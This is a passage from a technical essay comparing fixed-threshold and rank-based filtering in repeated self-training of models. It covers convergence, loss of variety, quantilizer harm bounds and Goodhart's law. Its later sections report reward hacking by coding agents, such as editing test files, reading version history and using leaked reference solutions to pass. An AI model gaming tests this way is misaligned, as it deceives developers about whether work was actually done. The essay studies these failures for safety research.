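where the correlation is between the arms' pass probabilities under the proxy and their true average scores. A higher threshold often increases the first factor, and it eventually turns the second negative.

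Repetition makes both effects stronger. The loop converges to the good arm at a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.99 it converges to the most erratic of the other 99 arms, whose average score is 0.5. The outcome switches at a threshold of roughly 0.95 if the most erratic arm is as extreme as Russo's distribution allows.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same weakness in methods that imitate runs with a chosen total reward. Their gambling example has one safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose money on average. The data came from a policy that chose all three equally often. Among the runs that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used one of the gambles, which loses 2.5 on average. A policy that imitates those runs averages −0.17, however much data it learns from.

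In this example, drawing new data from the improved policy would help. The safe action always pays 1 and the gamble pays 1 only half the time, so each further round of keeping the runs that paid 1 doubles the odds that the policy picks the safe action. The average payoff rises to 0.3 after the second round and 0.61 after the third. But a threshold above 1 would remove the safe action in the first round, and no later round could bring it back.

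Paster and colleagues prove that imitation reliably achieves an outcome exactly when selecting for that outcome leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged. Winning a gamble fails this test because the gamble always pays off in the selected runs. To fix this, they group runs by behavior so that knowing a run's group does not help predict the environment's random events, then replace each run's reward with its group's average. This raised the average payoff on the gambling task from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.0. It also raised the normalized score from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. They designed all three tasks to be random, so the results show that the problem can be serious, but not how common it is.

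Rescaling the scores can favor lucky outcomes even without a threshold. Štrupl and colleagues compare an arm that always gives a reward of 1 with one that gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise 0. Weighting by reward favors the steady arm, which averages 1 against 0.67. But if each reward r is first replaced by 3^r, the steady arm has a weight of 3 and the variable arm an average weight of 11/3, so repeated weighting converges to the worse arm. The example refutes an earlier claim that increasing transformations of this kind leave the best policy unchanged.

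### A steady arm and a lucky one

A rank-based filter can fall into the same trap, and a simple case shows exactly when. Arm A always scores 0.7. Arm B scores 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.1. The starting policy picks each half the time and averages 0.4. B's share of the choices then develops as follows:

| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average score in the limit |
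|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.6 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| Top 20% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0.7 |
| Top 8% | 50% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 97.7% | 0.1 |
| Top 5% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.6, A always passes and B passes a tenth of the time, so B's odds fall tenfold per round. (A threshold of 0.8 would delete A in the first round, so the fixed threshold protects against luck only if it lies at or below 0.7.)

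For the rank-based filter, let b be B's current share. A fraction 0.1b of all samples score 1, a fraction 1 − b score 0.7 and the rest score 0. The filter first takes the samples that score 1. If 0.1b ≥ q, they fill the quota, so every kept sample comes from B and A disappears. With equal starting shares, 5% of the samples score 1, so keeping the top 5% removes A in one round.

If the samples that score 1 do not fill the quota, samples from A usually fill the rest, and B's next share is

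0.1b / q.

B's share grows if q is below 0.1 and shrinks if q is above 0.1. The filter keeps some of B's zeros only when q is so large that A cannot fill the quota. It then keeps every sample from A, so A's share grows by a factor of 1/q each round until the formula applies. The loop therefore converges to B whenever q < 0.1 and to A whenever 0.1 < q < 1. At exactly q = 0.1, the shares never change.

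The starting shares affect only how fast the shares converge. The outcome depends on whether q is smaller than the chance that B beats A. If it is, B's samples survive the filter more often than A's. In general, if a lucky option beats a steady one with probability w, a rank-based filter converges to the lucky option when q < w, however badly that option does the rest of the time.

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) describes this behavior for the cross-entropy method, which also keeps a top percentage of its samples. It shows that when scores are noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of the score, not the average. In the example, the cutoff for B's top 5% is 1, which is above 0.7, while the cutoff for its top 20% is 0, which is below it. Keeping a smaller fraction makes the loop faster when scores are deterministic, but when they are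 noisy it also changes what the loop selects for.

Best-of-K behaves differently because it has no sharp cutoff. When nearly all samples come from A, an occasional sample from B wins its group with probability 0.1, compared with 1/K for a typical sample, so B's share can grow if K is above 10. When nearly all samples come from B, an occasional sample from A wins if none of the other K − 1 samples scores 1. This has probability 0.9^(K−1), which exceeds 1/K for every K from 2 to 34. For K between 11 and 34, the share of whichever arm is rare therefore grows, and the loop settles on a mixture. With K = 20, it ends with about 82% of choices on B and an average score of about 0.21, roughly half that of the starting policy.

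Some methods select for the average instead. Goschin and colleagues propose a proportional variant of the cross-entropy method that effectively optimizes the expected value. Faithful labels also work, since A then passes 70% of the time and B 10%, so each round multiplies A's odds by seven. A developer who wants to keep the top 5% can score each option several times and rank the averages. With ten attempts per option, B's average reaches 0.7 less than once in 100,000 cases, so the filter almost always selects A over B. The extra scoring takes little compute if the noise comes from a judge that can reread the same text, but a lot if an agent has to repeat a long task.

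## Small samples and imperfect fitting

In a real round, the developer draws a limited number of samples, so the training data only approximate the filtered distribution f_t. Fine-tuning produces a model that only approximates the training data. Both errors tend to make the two filters behave more alike, because a rank-based filter may stop before it reaches the argmax set, and a fixed-threshold filter keeps changing the model after the first round.

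### Answers that never turn up

To isolate the effect of limited sampling, suppose that each new model reproduces the kept samples in the same proportions and can produce nothing else. An answer missing from one batch then has probability zero in every later round.

In the running example, a batch of 100 samples from the starting model has only about a 10% chance of containing an answer that scores 1.0. If the developer keeps the top tenth of each batch, the loop almost always ends at the highest score in its first batch. (Once the filter has kept such an answer, it makes up at least a tenth of the next model's output, and another batch of 100 would miss it less than once in 30,000 tries.) The possible endings are:

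| Score at which the loop ends | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 54% |
| 1.0 | 10% |

The average final score is 0.87, compared with 1.00 under exact fitting. The developer would need a first batch of about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of reaching the argmax set.

A small sample affects the fixed threshold of 0.7 less. About 11 of the 100 samples pass, and their expected average score is 0.81, the same as under exact fitting. The best answers are usually missing from the batch, but exact fitting would have given them only 0.9% of the probability.

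### Copying wears away variety

Limited sampling also affects a model whose answers all pass the fixed threshold. With exact fitting, further rounds of training leave this model unchanged. If each round instead copies a limited sample of its answers, the model slowly loses variety.

We can measure variety by H, the probability that two independent samples from the model are different texts. Suppose the next model copies N kept samples. Two draws from the new model come from the same kept sample with probability 1/N, and are then identical. Otherwise they come from two separate samples of the old model, which differ with probability H. On average, therefore,

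H_(t+1) = (1 − 1/N) H_t.

After ten rounds, 0.75^10, or 5.6%, of the original variety remains when N = 4, compared with 0.99^10, or 90%, when N = 100. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when a small population loses gene variants by chance.

Drift leaves each answer's expected share unchanged, whatever its score, so the chance that an answer eventually takes over equals its current share. In the running example, a loop that copies the passing answers would have a 91% chance of ending on a text that scores 0.8 and a 0.9% chance of ending on one that scores 1.0. With copying, the only stable models are those that always give the same text.

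A smoother model can lose variety at the same rate. *SN-EDA* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies search algorithms that repeatedly fit a bell curve to their best samples. It shows that if all scores are equal, each fit to M samples multiplies the curve's expected variance by 1 − 1/M, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean.

The two filters differ in how many samples they keep. Suppose the developer draws 40 answers to a prompt in each round, and four pass in the first. A fixed-threshold filter keeps those four, and from then on all 40 pass. After ten rounds, resampling has left 0.75 × (39/40)^9, or about 60%, of the variety in the pass set. A filter that keeps the top tenth keeps four samples in every round, so resampling alone would leave 5.6%, before counting the narrowing that ranking is meant to produce. Best-of-K keeps one answer per prompt, which makes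 the factor 1 − 1/N zero, so a copying model would have only one answer per prompt after one round.

Language models don't copy the kept answers this faithfully. One network answers every prompt, and a light round of fine-tuning mostly shifts it toward habits that the kept answers share. For a habit such as checking the arithmetic, the relevant N is the number of kept answers across all prompts. If that number is 2,000, resampling removes only 0.05% of the variety in the habit per round, even when each prompt contributes a single answer. Generalization can also bring back an answer that never turned up, because the model may learn the parts of that answer from other prompts.

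Sharing also has a drawback. If one way of writing comes to dominate on the prompts that supply most of the training data, it may crowd out the alternatives on other prompts.

### A bell curve refitted to its own best samples

Now suppose samples are unlimited but the model can represent only bell curves (normal distributions), which don't match the shape of the filtered samples. Each output is a number that serves as its own score. The model starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each round, the developer filters the samples and fits a new bell curve to those kept. The best fit in KL divergence is the curve with the same mean and variance as the kept samples.

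Let z be the point on the starting curve with a fraction q of the samples above it, and φ(z) the height of the curve there. Since the derivative of φ(x) is −x φ(x), the integral of x φ(x) from z upward is φ(z). The mean of the kept samples is therefore

λ = φ(z)/q.

Integrating x² φ(x) by parts gives z φ(z) + q, so the average square of the kept samples is 1 + zλ. Subtracting the square of the mean gives their variance:

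c = 1 + zλ − λ².

Every later round is the same except for its scale. It moves the mean up by λ times the current standard deviation and multiplies the standard deviation by √c. The steps form a geometric series, and the total distance is

λ (1 + √c + c + …) = λ / (1 − √c).

If the filter keeps the top half, then z = 0, λ = 0.798 and √c = 0.603, so the mean cannot rise by more than 2.01 times the starting standard deviation. If it keeps the top tenth, then z = 1.282, λ = 1.755 and √c = 0.411, and the limit is 2.98 times the starting standard deviation.

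Zhang and colleagues used the same formulas and tested them in a simulation. For a filter that keeps the top 35%, the formula gives a limit of 2.28, and the simulated loop stopped at 2.26 with 100,000 samples per round. Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf, in *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm*, had already found that the distance depends only on the percentage selected, provided the score always rises in the same direction.

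The loop stalls because fitting a bell curve loses the most useful part of the data, the long tail of high scores. The kept half of the samples has this tail on one side and a sharp edge at the cutoff on the other, whereas a bell curve is symmetric. In the starting model, 0.135% of samples score above 3, and keeping the top half doubles that share to 0.27%. In the bell curve fitted to the kept samples, the share is only 0.013%, so training on the better half has made the very best outputs about ten times rarer than in the starting model.

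A single strict selection can therefore beat any number of lenient ones. The top 1% of the starting model's samples average 2.67, and the loop that keeps the top half never reaches that average.

The same misfit has the opposite effect under a fixed threshold. If τ is at the starting mean of 0, the first round keeps the top half of the samples, and the curve fitted to them has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. With exact fitting, the mean would stay there. But the fitted curve extends below the threshold, which is now 1.32 standard deviations below the mean, so 9.3% of its samples fail. Removing them raises the mean to 0.91 in the second round, and the third round raises it to 0.95.

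The mean score develops as follows:

| Filter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 10, exact fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 3.37 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 2.48 | 2.77 | 2.98 | 6.51 |

After ten rounds of exact fitting, the top-half filter is 2.57 ahead of the threshold. With the bell curve it is only 0.97 ahead.

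### Premature convergence

Researchers in evolutionary computation call this kind of stall premature convergence. Their estimation of distribution algorithms run essentially the loop described here, but on candidate designs or parameter settings instead of texts. According to a brief review of the field in *MF-EDA* (2026), Kern and colleagues found that the variance of the fitted curve shrinks from one generation to the next, and that fitting a mixture of several bell curves gave no clear advantage.

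The most direct remedy is to widen the fitted curve before sampling from it. To keep moving, the algorithm must multiply the variance by at least 1/c in each round, which is 2.75 for a filter that keeps the top half and 5.9 for the top tenth. A large constant multiplier would prevent the search from settling near an optimum, so some algorithms raise the multiplier when scores are improving and lower it otherwise. Another remedy is to move some of the new samples further in the direction the mean last moved.

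To restore the lost tail, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a lopsided one that has the same mean and variance but a longer tail in the direction of travel. When the filter keeps the top 35%, this raises the share of the variance that survives each round from 29% to 53%, and the limit on the distance from 2.28 to 4.12 standard deviations. On 24 standard test functions, the change brought a significant improvement in five of six settings. Algorithms that also widen the curve still did better, which suggests that the lost tail is only part of the problem.

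A gentler update also helps, such as fitting the new curve to a mixture of kept and unfiltered samples, which the guarantee of Akimoto and Ollivier also allows. Suppose the filter keeps the top half, and kept samples make up a share δ of the mixture. Each round then moves the mean by δλ standard deviations and multiplies the variance by 1 − δ²λ². With δ = 0.1, the first step is a tenth as long as without mixing, but the standard deviation shrinks by only 0.3% per round instead of 40%. The total distance the mean travels therefore rises from 2 to 25 initial standard deviations, though the gentler loop needs 27 rounds to pass the point where the original one stalls.

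It is hard to say how much of this carries over to language models. They are far more flexible than a bell curve, and the scores of their answers need not be distributed symmetrically. The RAFT runs of 2023 also levelled off far below the argmax, but we cannot tell from a flat reward curve alone whether lost variety was the cause.

### Why pass-or-fail training improves for several rounds

A pass-or-fail filter would finish in one round if the fitted model always passed. It doesn't, and a simple model of incomplete training shows what happens next. Suppose that each round moves the model only a fraction η of the way toward the distribution of the kept samples:

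p_(t+1) = (1 − η) p_t + η f_t.

f_t puts all its probability on passing answers, so each round multiplies the failure rate by 1 − η. With η = 0.3 and a starting pass rate of 11%, the pass rate rises to 38%, 56% and 69% in the first three rounds. Passing answers keep their relative frequencies throughout, so f_t is the success-conditioned distribution in every round. With incomplete training of this kind, the model approaches over many rounds the same distribution it would reach in one round of exact fitting.

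This explanation fails for methods that restart from the base model each round, as ReST-EM does. Their update is (1 − η) p_0 + η f_t, and since f_t never changes, the second round would produce the same model as the first. Any improvement in later rounds must come from better training data or from what the model learns across prompts.

Part of the gain from later rounds can come from prompts that had no passing answer at first. If the starting model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, there is a 28% chance that 32 samples will include a correct solution. If training on other problems raises the pass rate on this one to 3%, that chance rises to 62% in the next round. Once a correct solution is in the training data, the model can learn from it directly.

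The number of correct solutions per problem also matters. A problem with one correct solution in the first round may have ten in the next. Ten solutions represent the ways to solve it better than one does and, by the resampling formula, lose less variety.

### ReST-EM's rounds

The ReST-EM experiments used PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between rounds is still useful. Singh and colleagues ran the loop on MATH and on APPS, a set of introductory programming problems, and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

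On MATH, the large version of PaLM 2 gained most in the first round and a little more in later ones. It solved 41.0% of the test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Singh and colleagues also ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, to test whether more samples alone could match the later rounds. That model solved 40.3%.

The fair comparison is between 40.3% and 41.9%, because both results used about the same total number of samples. The 1.6-point advantage is consistent with a better model finding solutions that the first model misses, but it is small and apparently comes from one run of each kind. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000. They attributed this to possible variance in fine-tuning, but could not afford to repeat the runs.

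On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round. In the second round, the model got worse on the test problems while continuing to improve on the training problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH. The score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, also fell in later rounds. An analysis that assumes exact fitting cannot account for this failure, because it treats the training prompts as the whole task.

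The loop did not visibly destroy the variety in the model's solutions. Singh and colleagues measured how often at least one of K attempts solves a problem. A model that had collapsed to one solution per problem would gain nothing from extra attempts, but the trained model beat the base model for every K they tried, usually by the most at K = 1. When they took the most common answer among 64 attempts at each MATH problem, the trained model scored 48.8% and the base model 44.0%.

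### RAFT against GRPO

More recently, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared a pass-or-fail version of RAFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each round used 1,024 problems and four answers to each, and a program checked the final answers. RAFT fine-tuned the models only on the correct answers. GRPO compares each answer with the average for its problem, then raises the probability of better answers and lowers that of worse ones, so it also learns from failures.

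RAFT++ is a variant of RAFT that corrects for changes in the model while it is still training on the same batch. It weights each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and it limits how far a single token can pull the model. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests, in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters |
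|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Learning from successes alone thus gave nearly all of the benefit. RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed markedly after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is, fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and once it was low, accuracy barely improved. In a further run on the LLaMA model, they loosened the limit on how much a token's probability can rise. This kept entropy steadier, and the run ended with higher rewards than ordinary RAFT++. This result is the best evidence that the lost variety caused some of the slowdown, although the looser limit may also have helped in other ways.

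Resampling probably explains little of the loss. If about half the answers are correct, each round keeps about 2,000. By the formula above, 100 rounds would reduce the variety of a habit shared across problems by only about 5%. Few problems repeat, since 100 rounds cover at most an eighth of the collection. Part of the fall in entropy must come from the disappearance of wrong answers, but GRPO removes those too. The selection among habits described earlier is a likelier cause, because training only on successes never corrects overconfidence. The experiments don't isolate this effect.

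Xiong and colleagues tested a plain reinforcement learning method by removing one group of training data at a time. The biggest improvement came from dropping problems on which all four answers were wrong. A pass-or-fail filter drops these problems automatically, because none of their answers pass.

### A theory for limited samples

Liu and colleagues turn the idea that better models supply more training data into a theorem. They consider a fixed threshold τ and a developer who keeps n_t samples in round t, then chooses the best-fitting model from a finite set of M candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the next model's average reward is at least

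τ ( 1 − (Z/a) √( 2 ln(M/δ) / n_t ) ),

where Z is the average pass rate over all prompts and a is the lowest pass rate on any of them. With unlimited samples the square root vanishes, and one round guarantees an average reward of τ from any starting model. With few samples the guarantee is weaker, and the ratio Z/a weakens it further if some prompts pass far less often than the rest. Drawing several answers per prompt and keeping the first that passes brings the ratio closer to 1.

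For pass-or-fail rewards, the bound can feed into itself. A model with a higher pass rate x gets more training samples from the same number of questions n, which improves the guarantee for the next round. Liu and colleagues assume that nearly all questions have a pass rate of at least c times the average, with exceptions making up a fraction γ. Leaving out a small correction, the guaranteed pass rate after the next round is

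F(x) = 1 − γ − k/√x, with k = (1/c) √( 2 ln(M/δ) / n ).

With γ = 0 and k = 0.2, a model with a starting pass rate of 11% has a guaranteed pass rate of 40%, 68%, 76% and 77% in successive rounds, after which the guarantee levels off. Each round improves the guarantee if it is between about 4.4% and 77%. A model that starts at 4% gets no guarantee, because F(0.04) = 0. Using four times as many questions halves k and widens the range of improvement to between 1% and 89%.

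This broadly matches the experiments, where gains are large early on and smaller later, and a model that starts too weak has little chance of improving. Liu and colleagues use it to argue for starting with easy questions and moving to harder ones, so that the model passes often enough at each stage. They prove that this curriculum can give a better guarantee than a fixed mixture when the difficulty levels are moderately far apart.

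F is a lower bound, so the model may keep improving after F levels off. The number of questions required also depends heavily on M, the number of candidate models. If c = 0.5 and δ = 5%, 1,000 candidates require about 2,000 questions for k = 0.2. If we count every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters as a candidate, the requirement rises to roughly 16 trillion questions. Liu and colleagues argue that the effective number of candidates is small in practice, which is plausible for light fine-tuning but hard to verify.

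The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates fits the filtered distribution perfectly. It therefore covers the case of too few samples but not that of a model with the wrong shape, so it does not apply to the bell curve.

### Comparing the filters directly

The comparison of RAFT with GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward. Distinguishing a fixed threshold from ranking requires a graded score, so the comparison provides no evidence about how the two filters differ.

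Gulcehre and colleagues found in their translation experiments that a single threshold gave results similar to those of percentiles within each sentence. But they drew only a few batches, so the comparison mainly shows that it mattered little which good translations they picked from a batch. It doesn't show whether ranking would have kept improving the model after a fixed threshold had stopped doing so.

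An experiment on that question would start both filters with the same model, reward and number of kept samples, and would draw a fresh batch in every round. It would also need to run for several rounds, because in the bell-curve example the top-half filter and the threshold at the mean produce identical models after one round and differ by only 0.37 standard deviations after two. By the tenth round the difference is 0.97, and most of the change after that would come from the threshold.

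## Whether a fixed threshold limits the harm from a flawed reward

A proxy reward may give some outputs high scores that they don't deserve. We will call such outputs exploits. Both filters keep high-scoring exploits along with good outputs, and a filter that never stops selecting may end up keeping nothing else. This suggests a safety argument for the fixed threshold:

1. Strong selection on a proxy reward favors exploits over good outputs.
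2. A fixed threshold limits the total amount of selection, however long the loop runs.
3. A rank-based filter selects further in every round.
4. A fixed threshold is therefore safer when the loop runs for many rounds.

The argument is related to satisficing, an older idea in AI safety that means settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* discusses a model that trains on its own outputs and generates new ones conditional on a high reward. With a fixed reward target, the system resembles a satisficer, whereas a target such as the 95th percentile of past rewards rises as the model improves. The author prefers the rising target, so the safety argument is not a consensus.

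### When selection on a proxy backfires

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the law depends critically on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount (the tail of the error distribution).

Suppose an output's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An output that scores 4 points above average then has an expected quality 2 points above average. Half the apparent gain is error, but stricter selection still finds better outputs. If large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, the very highest scores may come mostly from errors, and strict selection can make the outputs worse. *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory. The number of paperclips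 a factory makes is normally a fair sign of how useful it is to its owner, but a factory that makes an extreme number is probably doing harm.

The first premise therefore holds for only some rewards. It may hold in the ReST translation experiments, since human raters liked the translations best after one batch, even though the reward kept rising.

### Taylor's cost bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much harm a limited amount of selection can do. Her 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, introduces the quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. One exact round of rank-based filtering does the same with the current model's distribution of outputs.

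Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of an output, which the score fails to count. Filtering makes each output at most 1/q times as probable as before, so

E_1[c] = Σ p_1(y) c(y) ≤ Σ ( p_0(y)/q ) c(y) = E_0[c] / q.

Selecting from the top tenth can therefore raise the expected harm at most tenfold, and selecting from the top hundredth at most a hundredfold. This holds for every non-negative measure of harm, so the developer does not need to know what the hidden harm is.

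No other method gets more expected utility with the same guarantee. If a method made some output more than 1/q times as probable, a cost that fell only on that output would break the bound. The best a method can do is raise the top outputs by the full factor and drop the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. *explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. (A KL penalty also keeps a model close to its starting point, but it limits an average over outputs, so a single rare output can grow by a much larger factor.)

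The bound extends directly to repeated rounds. After t exact rounds of ranking, each output is at most 1/q^t times as probable as it was at the start, so

E_t[c] ≤ E_0[c] / q^t.

Under a fixed threshold, the factor is 1/p_0(A) after the first round and never changes:

E_t[c] ≤ E_0[c] / p_0(A) for every t ≥ 1.

Over t rounds, best-of-K can multiply an output's probability by at most K^t, because an output can win among K^t draws only if at least one of the draws produced it. The same bound holds for the noisy user choices that Ferbach and colleagues study. They show that one round multiplies an output's probability by less than K, and for this reason describe a small K as a form of regularization.

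The ranking bound grows without limit, but the actual increase stops at 1/m, where m is the starting probability of the argmax set. For long texts, m may be extremely small, so the increase can still be very large.

### The running example with a flawed scorer

Now suppose that the answers scoring 1.0 in the running example exploit the scorer and are worthless as translations. The other scores are accurate, so the four kinds of answer have true values of 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0. The two filters then give these averages:

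| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth, average score | 0.356 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Top tenth, true average | 0.355 | 0.801 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.7, average score | 0.356 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Threshold of 0.7, true average | 0.355 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.801 |

An answer's harm is its score minus its true value. This difference is 1 for an exploit and 0 for any other answer. The starting model's expected harm is 0.001. The fixed threshold raises it to 0.0091, a factor of 1/0.11, or about 9.1. Three rounds of ranking raise it to 1, a factor of 10³. Both increases are the largest their bounds allow, because all the harm comes from answers that survive every round.

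In the ranked loop, the true average is highest after the second round, so there is no warning before the third round removes every useful answer. A developer who looked only at the score would think the third round was a complete success.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound compares the trained model with the starting model, so it is reassuring only if the starting model's expected harm is low. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the starting distribution comes from human demonstrations. People may leave some failures out of a reward function, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That reasoning is weaker for a language model, whose frequent mistakes may be ones its developers never make. In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a commenter points out that the guarantee fails if the hidden harm has no upper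 limit, and the author doubts that useful limits exist.

A flawed scorer can also reject good answers. The bound covers only harms, so it leaves out these lost benefits. Suppose one answer in a thousand is excellent but scores only 0.3. Both filters delete it in the first round, and no later round can restore it. *When to use quantilization* shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the starting distribution guarantees anything.

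The cap of 9.1 applies to harm that adds up over answers, but not to harm that depends on combinations of them. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that harm occurs only when two successive answers are both exploits, such as two commands that are harmless separately but delete a database together. The starting model produces such a pair once in a million tries. Filtering with a threshold of 0.7 makes each exploit 9.1 times as likely, so the pair becomes 83 times as likely. If the harm takes ten exploits in a row, that sequence becomes nearly four billion times as likely.

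### A strict threshold does the same damage

The bound depends only on the total amount of selection. A threshold that one answer in a thousand meets produces the same model as three rounds of keeping the top tenth, and the factor is 1,000 in both cases. In the running example, a threshold of 0.95 keeps only exploits, so the true average falls to zero in the first round. The second premise is correct, but the limit may be too high to prevent any harm.

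*When to use quantilization* makes it possible to calculate how strict the filter should be. Let k be the largest expected hidden cost that the starting model could have. If the filter keeps a share q of the starting model's outputs in total, the true average is at least

(average score of the kept outputs) − k/q.

In the running example, this guarantee depends on k as follows:

| Outputs kept | Average score | Guarantee if k = 0.001 | Guarantee if k = 0.01 |
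|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| Top 11% | 0.81 | 0.801 | 0.72 |
| Top 1% | 0.91 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.00 | 0 | −9 |

With k = 0.001, the best choice is to keep the top 1%, which takes a threshold of 0.85. With k = 0.01, it is to keep the top 11%, which takes a threshold of 0.7. The developer can't determine k from the scores, so they have to estimate it another way.

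The cap is also loosest on the hardest prompts. If the starting model meets the threshold on a prompt only once in a million tries, the cap's multiplier for that prompt is 1,000,000.

### Raising the threshold and stopping early

The limit also disappears if the developer keeps raising the threshold, which is tempting because further rounds bring no improvement once nearly every output passes. The cost factor then depends on the highest threshold used so far. In the running example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 and then to 0.95 eventually leaves only exploits, as ranking does.

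Ranking has a limit if the developer stops it early. One round of keeping the top tenth gives a factor of 10, close to the threshold's 9.1. A developer who will accept a factor of at most 100 can decide in advance to run two rounds. In the running example, two rounds give a slightly better true average than a threshold of 0.7.

A fixed threshold has the practical advantage of limiting selection without anyone having to intervene. At least under exact fitting, it adds no selection after the first round, however long the loop runs. A rank-based filter keeps selecting until someone stops the loop, and developers have no reason to stop it if they see only a rising score. Human ratings of a small sample after each round could give them one.

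Gradual selection might itself make training safer. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests letting a model's standard of good work rise gradually as its outputs are added to the training data, instead of asking for superhuman work at once. The author replies that this might avoid a sudden switch to a different kind of model, but that a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous system. The running example supports the reply, since the ranked loop raises its standard step by step and its true average still falls from its peak to zero in one round.

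### Exploits that pass

A fixed threshold keeps every exploit that passes. With a pass-or-fail check, these exploits get the same score as honest solutions, and the fixed-threshold and rank-based filters converge to the same distribution. In that case, the threshold gives no more protection than ranking in the long run.

Let h be the probability that the starting model passes honestly, and e the probability that it passes by an exploit. After one exact round, the share of exploits is

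e / (h + e).

If h is 10% and e is 0.1%, exploits make up 1% of the filtered answers. If the problem is harder and h is also 0.1%, they make up half.

A comment on *When to use quantilization* makes a similar point about teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Good teachers who care about real learning can pass without teaching to the test, but only if honest work usually meets the pass mark. Bad teachers will still try to game the test. The post's author replies that all the teachers might exploit the test as far as they can.

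### Evidence from coding agents

Most of the recent evidence on exploits comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit software projects and run commands. Automated tests decide whether an attempt earns a reward. The experiments use reinforcement learning instead of filtered fine-tuning, but the two are closely related. Russo shows that the first training step on successful samples points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that raises the success rate directly. The two procedures differ only in step size if the developer draws fresh samples after every step.

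A cap on growth gives little protection against an exploit that is already common, because a behavior that starts at 20% needs to grow only fivefold to reach 100%. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that during development, before its defenses were in place, agents read the project's version history, which can contain the finished solution, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. They edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% and downloaded the reference solution in 1.9%. These figures don't show whether training made the exploits more common.

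*Maco-RL* (2026) reports an early run on a set of coding tasks called CodeWorld in which agents exploited leaked copies of the reference code in 12.33% of all attempts, but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. One round of filtering that kept only the rewarded attempts would therefore make the exploit about 3.5 times as common in the training data as in the model's own output.

A fixed threshold would not necessarily stop the growth there. A general habit of looking for leaked code can become more common in every round, as the habit of checking arithmetic did in an earlier example. If the pass rates with and without the exploit stayed constant from round to round, each round would multiply the exploit's odds by 5.3, and its share would go from 12% to 43%, 80% and 96% in three rounds. This calculation is hypothetical, since the developers removed the leaks and protected the test files.

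Filtering favors exploits much less in a better-protected environment. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examined attempts by Qwen-Turbo after removing known leaks. About 60% passed. Agents retrieved ready-made solutions in only 4.32% of attempts, but 72.34% of these passed. One round of filtering would raise the share of such attempts to 5.2%, and by the same calculation as before, 16 rounds would raise it to half. Attempts that tampered with tests or searched the version history passed less often than average, so filtering would make them rarer. For the remaining exploits, the developers propose a monitor that inspects what information an agent used and corrects the reward.

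Stricter tests are an alternative, but they can also reject correct solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote additional tests meant to reject known exploits, and 61.9% of these tests failed on the correct solution. Such a test reduces h to zero, so any exploits that still pass make up all the training data for that problem.

### Spread to other tasks

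*Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on filtered synthetic data, then trained them by reinforcement learning in an environment built to study exploits. It measured exploits before and after training, and at each stage it also tested the models on the HumanEval programming problems, which are outside the training environment.

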